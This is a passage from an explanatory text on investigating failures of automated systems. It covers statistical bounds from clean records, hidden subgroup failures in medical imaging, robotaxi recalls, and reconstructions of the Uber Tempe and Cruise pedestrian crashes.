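Some shifts happen because people gain from the system's answer and change their behaviour to get it. NIST's reports mention masks that sellers advertised for thwarting face recognition. Payment rules can also change behaviour. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues cites a study of US hospitals before and after the government introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, while reported mortality among patients with sepsis fell. This suggests that hospitals had begun to record milder cases as sepsis, but it does not prove that they did so for the money, because honest use of the new codes could have had the same result. A change is more likely to be deliberate if it begins when people learn of a rule, occurs mainly among those who benefit from it, and goes just far enough to cross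 a threshold. At the car park, mud should cover the plates of permit holders and other drivers about equally often. If black tape appears only on cars without a permit, always makes their number look like a permit holder's, and moves to a different character after the operator retrains the model, the drivers are almost certainly doing it on purpose.

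## Testing whether the failure was a rare event

A system can fail suddenly even when neither the system nor the long-run mix of cases it receives has changed, as happened when the first car with a trailer reached the car park after three months. To attribute such a failure to a rare event, an investigator has to show that earlier versions of the system would have failed on the same case and that such cases have not become more frequent. A long record without failures is weaker evidence that something has changed than it seems.

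### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on each reading with probability p, independently of the other readings. The chance that n readings in a row are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

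p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report operations without complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and limit it to more than 30 trials. At 30 trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 10 percent, compared with the exact bound of 9.5 percent.

After 100,000 clean readings, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. The perfect record is compatible with up to 300 failures in the next 10 million readings. The true number could be zero, but a system that failed at the upper-bound rate would still produce 100,000 clean readings about one time in twenty.

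The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several probabilities. An operator who has seen none of ten kinds of failure in n readings might add up ten bounds and get 30/n, although the same readings give an upper bound of 3/n for all ten kinds together. The paper also warns against comparing risks estimated by different methods. If one system had no failures in 1,000 readings and another had one, the first has an upper bound of 0.3 percent and the second an observed rate of 0.1 percent. Someone who compares these two figures will wrongly prefer the second system, whose own upper bound is about 0.47 percent.

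### Why more readings may not help

The rule counts independent trials, and thousands of readings can amount to a single trial. Suppose an ice storm hits the town once every five years on average and makes every number plate unreadable for two days. If storms arrive at random, the chance that a two-year trial contains none is

e^(−2/5) ≈ 0.67

At 1,000 cars a day, an otherwise perfect plate reader would make 730,000 correct readings in a two-year trial with no storm, and the rule of three would put its failure rate at no more than about 4 per million. But the storms cause an average of 2,000 failures every five years, or about 1,100 per million readings, so the supposed upper bound is too low by a factor of roughly 270. Two out of three two-year trials would have no storm and produce this misleading bound. A trial would have to last 15 years to have a 95 percent chance of including at least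 one storm.

Installing more cameras in the same town does not shorten the wait, because one storm affects them all. Using ten car parks in regions with unrelated weather would shorten it considerably, because the chance that none of them has an ice storm in two years is e^(−4), or about 2 percent.

### One failure in two years, then three in a month

Suppose a certain failure occurs once in 24 months and then three times in the month after that. If the rate is constant, each of the four failures had a 1 in 25 chance of falling in the last month. The probability that at least three of them did is

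4 × (1/25)³ × (24/25) + (1/25)⁴ ≈ 0.00025

or about 1 in 4,000, which is strong evidence that something changed.

If the investigator picked out that month only because of its three failures, the probability is 25 times as high, or 0.6 percent. The calculation also assumes that the system handled the same number of cases each month. If twice as many cars came in the last month as in each earlier month, its share of all readings was 2 in 26, and the probability for a month chosen in advance rises to 0.17 percent. For a fleet that is growing quickly, counting trips is better than counting months.

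Clustering weakens the evidence of a change even more. If one storm caused all three recent failures, there were only two independent events, one in the first 24 months and one in the last month. The chance that at least one of two events falls in the last month is 1 − (24/25)², or about 8 percent, so this is almost no evidence of a change. A single storm can even cause several failures in one vehicle. In May 2026, a passenger told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that her driverless taxi got stuck in flood water three times on one trip, in a church car park, then near a college, then under a bridge.

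An investigator who counts storms instead of failures has to decide which failures belong together, and can easily merge too many. Failures on the same date may not belong to the same storm, because a faulty software update also affects many vehicles at once. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. On 22 September 2025, one of them slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The recall covers only the software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release. Those dates point to a change in the software rather than a rare event, since school buses are common.

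Replaying the recorded case through earlier versions of the system can settle what the counts leave open.

### Groups on which the system always failed

A failure can go unnoticed even when the case is common. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied unlabelled subgroups on which a model does badly even though its average performance looks good.

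Their main example is pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and found that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The first row of the table gives the probability that the model ranks a random image with a pneumothorax above a random one without.

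| | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 60% |

The overall ranking figure was 0.87 because 80 percent of the cases had a drain. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose lives could be in danger, than on patients whom doctors were already treating. If a hospital moved such a model from its wards to its emergency department, where few patients have a drain yet, performance would drop sharply on the first day, even though the model had always been this poor at finding an untreated pneumothorax.

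A model can have an excellent average and still perform worse on such a group. One model for hip fractures detected 98.1 percent of 643 fractures, but only 91.1 percent of the 81 cervical fractures, which are in the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures therefore made up 13 percent of the cases but about seven of the twelve that the model missed. The same problem can arise when a system has no recorded failures. If only 100 of the car park's 100,000 correct readings were made in snow, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate in snow at 3 percent, not 3 in 100,000.

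Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find hidden groups. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label them, but they will miss any group they did not think of. They can also look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a group with only a few cases. The third way is to have a program sort the images into clusters by the model's internal features and compare error rates. This worked for the chest drains, which appeared in 17 percent of the images in the high-error cluster and 84 percent of those in the low-error cluster. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, it barely separated the known subgroups.

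Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, suggest that clustering images by the model's features can fail because those features may leave out whatever seems irrelevant to the diagnosis, as can also happen in the tests for distribution shift. They therefore work from the images themselves. They use a Fourier transform to measure how much of each X-ray consists of coarse patterns and how much of fine ones, then cluster X-rays with similarly shaped profiles. The model's performance varied more between these clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of healthy and ill patients, in some cases nearly twice as much.

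The images can be grouped without labels, but an investigator still needs labels to find out which cluster the model performs poorly on. A very unusual profile doesn't reliably mean the model will do worse on an image. In several of the datasets the model did much worse on images with such profiles, but in one Spanish collection it did better on them for two of the three conditions. Results for small groups also vary a lot by chance.

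Groups are easiest to form from recorded details such as age, scanner and hospital, and *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* recommends testing each relevant group separately. But nobody had recorded the chest drains, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter don't always correspond to the details developers have.

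### Searching for near misses

After a failure that seems to be the first of its kind, the investigator should look for similar cases in the archive and check how the system handled them. The search should include near misses, such as a correct answer that barely passed the threshold or a mistake that an attendant corrected before it did harm. If the car park's archive has earlier pictures of cars with trailers, the results could support several explanations.

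| Earlier trailers in the archive | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The system misread them all | It always failed on trailers, and nobody noticed |
| It read them correctly, with scores just above the threshold | The weakness is old, and a small margin hid it |
| It read them correctly, with high scores | Something has changed, or the latest trailer is unlike the others |
| There are none | Rarity remains a possible explanation |

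The search must not depend on what the system recognized. A search of the occasions on which a car reported smoke will leave out the smoke it missed. Fire service records are better, because the investigator can compare the times and places of fires with the cars' routes. Weather records and complaints serve the same purpose.

Judging whether a failure was rare also requires counting the successes. After one of its driverless taxis drove into a smoky fire scene, Amazon's Zoox spent about two weeks in summer 2026 reviewing similar events and called the incident "the only event of this kind". The company's account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), does not give the number of times its cars had met heavy smoke and stayed out. One failure in 500 encounters would suggest bad luck or an unusual fire, while a failure in the only encounter would suggest that the cars could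 not handle heavy smoke at all.

Outside sources may record earlier cases that the official account omits. Waymo's report to NHTSA on a flooded road in San Antonio begins its chronology on 20 April 2026. According to Traffic Technology Today, people had already pulled another empty Waymo car from high water in the same city on 4 April.

### Smoke, road works and flood water

A driverless car can fail to recognize a hazard, or recognize it and then respond wrongly. These faults need different repairs. For example, if a car detects floodwater but drives into it anyway, training it on more pictures of floods will not fix the problem.

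The Zoox case was mainly a recognition failure. On 20 June 2026, an empty car drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no traffic cones. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under the guidance of a remote employee. According to the filing, the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The hard braking suggests that the car eventually detected something, but too late to stay out. Zoox issued a safety recall for all 105 cars and released new software on 15 July. It describes the update as enhancing an existing ability to detect smoke, so its engineers had evidently expected smoke of some kind.

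Waymo's freeway case involved both kinds of failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of cars driving into construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, where the cars did not recognize signs that closed the ramps. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, where the cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo explains that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the zone. An investigator could tell which happened only from each car's logs. The new software is meant to improve both recognition and priorities, and it slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone.

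Twelve of the 13 entries fell on two days, so they are unlikely to be independent. Cars with identical software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, although the filing doesn't give the number of closures. After the Phoenix entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how well the cars identified closures. The Bay Area entries followed a month later, which suggests the first repair was too narrow.

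According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the empty car in San Antonio detected water it might not be able to cross on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, but "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it into a creek. The Next Web attributes this to decision software that had no rule forcing the car to stop for water in its path.

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. While it worked on a final remedy, it kept them from driving where and when fast roads were more likely to flood. On 20 May, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta, and Waymo halted service there and in three Texas cities, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported. Service in San Antonio had been paused since late April. According to The Next Web, the Atlanta flooding began before the National Weather Service issued its flash flood alert, so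 a restriction that waited for the alert would have come too late.

The failures in the two cities may have had different causes. The passenger who spoke to AJC said her taxi entered a flooded road at normal speed, whereas the car in San Antonio had slowed down. If she was right, her taxi may not have recognized the water at all, in which case a new rule about stopping for water would not have been enough.

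### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up and some had to wait in traffic.

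By this account, the cars recognized the dark traffic lights but failed in what they did next. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

Waymo says that the same procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. It could work in those and still fail in a larger one if the larger one produced more requests than the remote workers could answer. For example, suppose there are 1,000 cars, each car in the dark area makes two requests an hour, and ten remote workers can each answer 60 requests an hour. If a power cut affects a tenth of the cars, they send 200 requests an hour, well below the 600 that the workers can answer. If it affects a third, they send 667, and the queue grows by 67 an hour. After three hours, about 200 cars are waiting,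 and a new request takes 20 minutes to answer. Stuck cars also block other cars, a problem that Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, connects with treating each vehicle as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have lost contact with the remote workers. An investigator could tell the two explanations apart by comparing when each request left the car, when it arrived and when a worker answered it.

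The size of the failure is in dispute. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled. Axios put the whole fleet in the city at about 1,000, so the authority's figure probably counts stoppages, some of them by the same car. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on the company's own data. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo objected that some of these were unrelated to dark traffic lights and included ordinary waits in traffic. One could estimate how many stoppages the power cut added by subtracting the number on a normal Saturday, but the power cut also slowed other traffic, so some of the added stoppages may still be ordinary waits.

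The effect on emergency services is clearer. SFCTA reported that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires. KTVU reported in *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and that emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case.

### The dispute over edge cases

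Engineers use the term "edge case" for an unusual situation at the limits of a system's abilities. In a letter to developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) rejected the term for fires, crashes and similar events: "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" The agency had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, and called the inability to "detect and appropriately respond" a functional insufficiency. This wording covers failures to recognize as well as to act.

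Zoox submitted the first version of its report to NHTSA on the same day, and stated in it that the smoke event was the only one of its kind. Both claims can be true, because Zoox was counting heavy smoke in its own fleet of 105 cars, while NHTSA was counting every kind of emergency scene across the industry. A fire scene with no cones and thick smoke hiding it is rare, but emergencies are part of city traffic. Any failure is unique if it is described in enough detail. An investigator should therefore choose the category before counting, and base it on what the system ought to have done. For the Zoox car, the category would be every time something blocked its view of the road ahead.

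How rare a situation is also depends on the number of trips considered. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* quotes a company statement that Waymo provides over half a million trips a week. At that rate, a situation that arises on one trip in a million will occur about every two weeks across the fleet, even though most passengers will never see it.

Rarity can explain why testing missed a fault, but it is a poor excuse if the designers could have foreseen the case. TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026) classed temporary roadworks as an edge case, yet the Phoenix closures were planned in advance and had signs. In San Antonio, the car had identified the water, so the lack of earlier floods in its record can't explain why it drove on. The missile warning of 1960 also had a predictable trigger, because the Moon, which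 set it off, rises every day.

The power cut was only partly a rare event. Losing a third of the city's traffic lights at once is unusual, but a single dark light is routine. Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and was adapting them to its current scale. The growth of the fleet had therefore used up a margin, as dirt on a lens does, and the loss became apparent during the power cut.

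A failure that could cause severe harm also deserves its own test, even if it almost never happens. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox wrote that "under certain rare scenarios" a stopped car might lose track of a person lying right beside it and start to drive.

Such tests can take far fewer trips than waiting for the case to turn up. Suppose outside records show that cars meet heavy smoke on one trip in 100,000. If a developer stages 30 different smoky scenes and the car handles them all, then by the rule of three its failure rate in smoke is at most about 10 percent, and smoke causes at most about one failure per million trips. Ordinary driving would need 3 million trips without a smoke-related failure to support the same claim. The calculation assumes that the staged scenes resemble real ones, including in their variety, so 30 runs through the same smoke machine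 on an empty test track are closer to one trial than to 30.

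## Reconstructing a single failure from its records

After a single serious accident, an investigator has no error rate to analyse and so can't use most of the tests described so far. The records of that one event can still show at which step between the scene and the action the system went wrong, but not how often it would do so again.

### From records to a timeline

Suppose the car park's barrier comes down on a car. The investigator first copies everything the devices recorded, before anyone restarts them. The investigator also photographs the scene at this stage, because dents and tyre marks are evidence that doesn't depend on the system's files.

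The next step is to align the clocks, since the camera, the computer and the barrier each have their own. An event that two devices recorded, such as the blow itself, gives the difference between their clocks at that moment. If one clock runs slow, the investigator needs two such events. A camera that is 3 seconds behind the computer at 10:00 and 4 seconds behind at 10:10 was about 3.6 seconds behind at 10:06, if it lost time steadily. Much smaller errors matter on the road, where a car at 45 mph travels 4 metres in 0.2 seconds.

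The investigator can then build a timeline showing the sensor data, the model's output, the decision logic's response and the machine's movement at each moment. The step to examine is the first one that produced a wrong result from correct inputs.

Finally, the investigator replays the recording with one factor changed, such as the model version. This resembles the two-by-two replay, but uses one case instead of thousands. The replay is reliable only until the changed system would have acted differently. If it would have kept the barrier up, for example, the camera would have recorded different pictures from then on, and a simulator has to supply them.

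### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system, with a human operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash, and the timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first detection in it came from radar and the later ones from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

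| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
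| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognizes an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans to slow gradually |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which happened at 39 mph. She did not brake until 0.7 seconds after it.

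The software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, and a goal that depended on its classification. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to follow the lane. An object classified as unknown had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated a woman who was walking steadily across the road as a new object. It could not calculate her speed or direction from a single position. At a typical walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved about 4 metres sideways between the first detection and the first "bicycle" label. From all her positions over that time, the software could have calculated that she was heading for the car's lane. When a label did last for a moment, the goal attached to it was wrong,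 so the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, because the software was not designed to account for jaywalking. Even if it had classified her correctly, it would not have assigned her a goal at that location. It could have predicted that she would cross only from her measured speed, and only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

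### Why "the system did not see her" is wrong

Radar detected the woman when the car was still about 108 metres from the point of impact, judging by the speeds and the one distance in the report. The system tracked her until the crash and reported no sensor failure. Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days before the crash, but the early detections make this an unlikely cause. The system made its errors in classifying her and predicting her path, so a longer-range sensor would not have corrected them.

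NTSB investigators who visited the crash site at the same hour in the following days found that visibility was considerably better than in the dashboard camera's video. The pedestrian appears in the videos only about two seconds before the impact, so an investigator with only the dashboard video might have blamed the darkness.

The timeline also places the decisive error roughly 2.2 seconds before the impact, when the car had its last chance to stop before reaching the pedestrian. The software had classified her as a bicycle and was predicting that it would stay in the next lane. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph.

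The software behaved as designed in the final 1.2 seconds. If avoiding a collision required more braking than the limits allowed, it waited one second before acting, which Uber called action suppression. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During this second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert them when the delay began. If it still could not avoid the collision after the delay, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

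The operator looked down towards her phone from six seconds until one second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### Changing one factor at a time

Uber's system switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated what these would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. In 17 of them, the braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

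Volvo chose the variations and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so these results do not mean that the chance of avoiding the crash was 85 percent. They are also hard to reconcile with the stated limits of the braking system, which could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph and reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. The car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, and slowing it to less than 10 mph would take a reduction of more than 33 mph.

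Uber ran a different test, described in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, by feeding the sensor data from the crash into its September 2018 software. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time. It kept the tracking history after a change of classification and no longer used action suppression, among other changes. The test therefore suggests that the new software would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. Uber could have tested this by adding the changes to the old software one by one. The developers had also had six months after the crash to work on the software, so success on this one case is weak evidence about others.

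A rough calculation can separate two of the factors. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognized the emergency.

| Change to the final 1.2 seconds | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| None | Impact at 39 mph |
| Brake immediately, within Uber's limits | Impact at 31 to 35 mph |
| Brake immediately, as hard as the car could | Stop 1 to 2 metres short of her |
| The same, but the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond | Impact at about 14 mph |

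Removing only the one-second delay would have made little difference, because the limits on braking would still have made it build up slowly. Removing both could have saved her life. An investigator who changed only the delay might wrongly conclude that the emergency design hardly mattered.

### What a counterfactual can prove

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. If an attentive operator would have prevented the crash, the operator's distraction contributed to it. If Volvo's emergency braking would have prevented it, switching that system off also contributed. Both claims can be true, so neither factor has to be the only cause.

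A factor can contribute to a failure without having changed. Volvo's automatic braking was off whenever Uber's system drove, and the assumption about crosswalks was part of the design. The operator had also been distracted earlier that night. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without an accident. Uber's test vehicles had covered the route about 50,000 times. The crash happened when a person crossed at a place and time where nothing made up for these existing weaknesses. An investigator who searched only for a recent change could have missed all of them.

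The reverse test can mislead too. Suppose a number plate is covered in mud and also belongs to a new series that the software can't read. Either problem is enough to keep the barrier closed, so neither cleaning the plate nor updating the software would open it by itself. If changing one factor has no effect, the investigator should also try changing it together with others.

Investigators have to select the factors that someone could reasonably have controlled, which takes judgement as well as evidence. The woman would have survived if she had set out a minute later, for example, but nobody can base a safety rule on that. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and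 Arizona's weak oversight. The agency does not assign fault or legal liability, so "probable cause" is not a finding of blame.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

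In a filing to a California regulator, Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, both of which it had hired. Exponent measured time from the moment the taxi first touched the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
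| −0.3 | The taxi's software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault because one wheel has turned by a different amount from the others |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

After detecting a collision, the software used the object's last tracked position to estimate which side of the taxi had been hit. The pedestrian was lying on the road with only her raised leg in view of the lidar sensors, and the software wrongly placed her beside the taxi. It therefore classified the collision as a side impact, which it treated as less serious. Its response was to pull over in the outermost lane rather than make the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

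The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled a lane edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The taxi drove on, reaching 7.7 mph. A camera on the left showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The taxi stopped because of the difference in wheel rotation, without recognizing that someone was underneath.

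The classification had been unstable, as in Tempe, but Exponent ruled this out as a contributor to the dragging because, after a collision, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. The taxi would probably have stayed where it was if the software had identified a frontal impact or if the map had been right.

Whether the taxi could have avoided the first impact is harder to judge. Exponent wrote that the impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. But it also calculated that the taxi would have avoided her completely by braking as late as 0.78 seconds before contact. That moment came more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her, so a taxi that braked at once for that collision should have stopped in time.

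Exponent also concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that a driver would need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake. That is at least 3.1 seconds in all, and only 2.9 were available. For an expected hazard, its figures total 2.2 to 2.8 seconds, so a driver who was already watching the woman standing in the next lane might have stopped in time. The conclusion about the dragging does not depend on such a narrow margin. According to Exponent, an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

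### What Cruise disclosed, and when

Cruise had a 14-second video within minutes, but it ended before the dragging. The police let the company take the taxi away in exchange for a copy of the video, so Cruise kept the main evidence. A 45-second video that showed the dragging was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but staff were not notified until 6:28. A contractor had photographed a trail of blood at the scene. At 3:45, an engineer who had examined data from Cruise's remote-assistance centre told colleagues in an internal chat that the taxi had moved after the impact, apparently with the pedestrian underneath.

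Senior managers discussed the dragging that morning but decided not to correct the company's public statement. Staff were still telling reporters well into the afternoon that the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact. At a meeting with NHTSA, they tried to show the full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging. They sent the agency the video at 1:40 p.m.

An hour later, Cruise filed its first written report to NHTSA. It left out the dragging, although the rules then required a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise's second report, on 10 October, repeated the account and said there were no updates. Cruise included the dragging only in its third report, due after 30 days. A timeline based on the first two reports would have ended when the taxi first stopped, before the dragging, which was the failure that most needed explaining.

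*Forbes* had made the dragging public on 6 October. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged in a statement that one reason was the department's claim that the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead them. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but none of the regulators. It could not establish for certain which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles. The chief executive resigned and nine other executives lost their jobs, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

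### When the company holds the evidence

Outside investigators often need the company's help to read its files. In the Tempe case, Uber supplied a playback of the sensor data at the NTSB's request. The group that examined the automation consisted of one NTSB investigator, Uber's chief of staff for the project and a technical adviser from Volvo. Company staff know the system best, but their employers have an interest in the result.

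The NTSB checked Uber's records of the car's movements against data from Volvo's control modules, and the two matched. But the modules did not record how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian, so that part of the timeline comes from Uber's data alone. The simulations are even harder to check because Uber and Volvo each ran their own.

An investigator can test a company's simulator by first checking whether it reproduces the actual crash, including every change of classification. The investigator then chooses other recorded trips to simulate and hides their outcomes from the people who run the simulator. If the simulator gets those outcomes wrong, its prediction of what would have happened in the crash with one factor changed deserves little trust.

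Exponent used data, documents and a display program from Cruise, and said it could not guarantee that this material was accurate or complete. The published version of its analysis has whole pages blacked out, including much of the section on how the software interpreted the impact, so readers can't check how Exponent reached some of its conclusions. Stanford CIS noted the heavy redactions and described Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. That is a reason to check its work, but not proof of bias, and some of its findings were plainly unfavourable to Cruise.

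Redaction can also hide the basic facts an investigator needs to compare accidents. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports to NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was engaged in each car, but the public versions conceal the description of the crash, the software version and whether the car was within the system's intended operating area. Tesla claimed all three as confidential business information.

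Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether the two cars were running the same release, or whether a later release fixed the problem. NHTSA can demand such details, as it did in the Tesla visibility investigation, but other researchers have to rely on what the agency publishes. The same problem exists in Europe, where the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's supervised driving system in April 2026 and, according to Popa, sealed its safety review at the company's request.

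## Dividing a drop in accuracy among several causes

An investigation may find more than one cause. If the car park's camera received new firmware in the same month as a new plate series came out, the operator will want to know how much of the drop in accuracy each change caused. There may be no single answer, because the effect of one change can depend on the other.

### Why the effects do not add up

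Suppose that with the old firmware the system misreads 1 percent of Bs and 6 percent of 8s in the third place on the plate. The new firmware blurs the picture slightly, and the system misreads 16 percent of 8s but still 1 percent of Bs. The new series then makes 8 nine times as common as B. The table shows the accuracy on that character for each combination of firmware and series.

| | B and 8 equally common | 8 nine times as common |
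|---|---|---|
| Old firmware | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| New firmware | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The sensor change alone lowers accuracy by 5 points and the prevalence shift alone lowers it by 2, but together they lower it by 11. The other 4 points come from the combination, because the new firmware reduces accuracy only on 8s and the new series contains many more of them.

Adding the changes one at a time gives a result that depends on the order. If the sensor changes first, it costs 5 points and the prevalence shift costs another 6. If the prevalence shifts first, it costs 2 points and the sensor change costs another 9. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game, is the average over all orders:

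sensor change: (5 + 9) / 2 = 7

prevalence shift: (2 + 6) / 2 = 4

The shares add up to the full 11 points. For n causes, let v(S) be the drop in accuracy when only the changes in the set S have happened. The share of cause i is then

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of changes in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the changes in S come before i. The work grows quickly, because ten causes have 1,024 combinations.

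### What the shares mean

The shares of 7 and 4 points are a way of dividing the drop between the two causes, and they do not predict how much a repair would gain. Restoring the old firmware now would raise accuracy from 85.5 to 94.5 percent, a gain of 9 points. Undoing the prevalence shift instead would gain 6 points. These gains add up to 15 points, more than the 11-point drop, because each includes the 4 points that come from the combination of the two causes.

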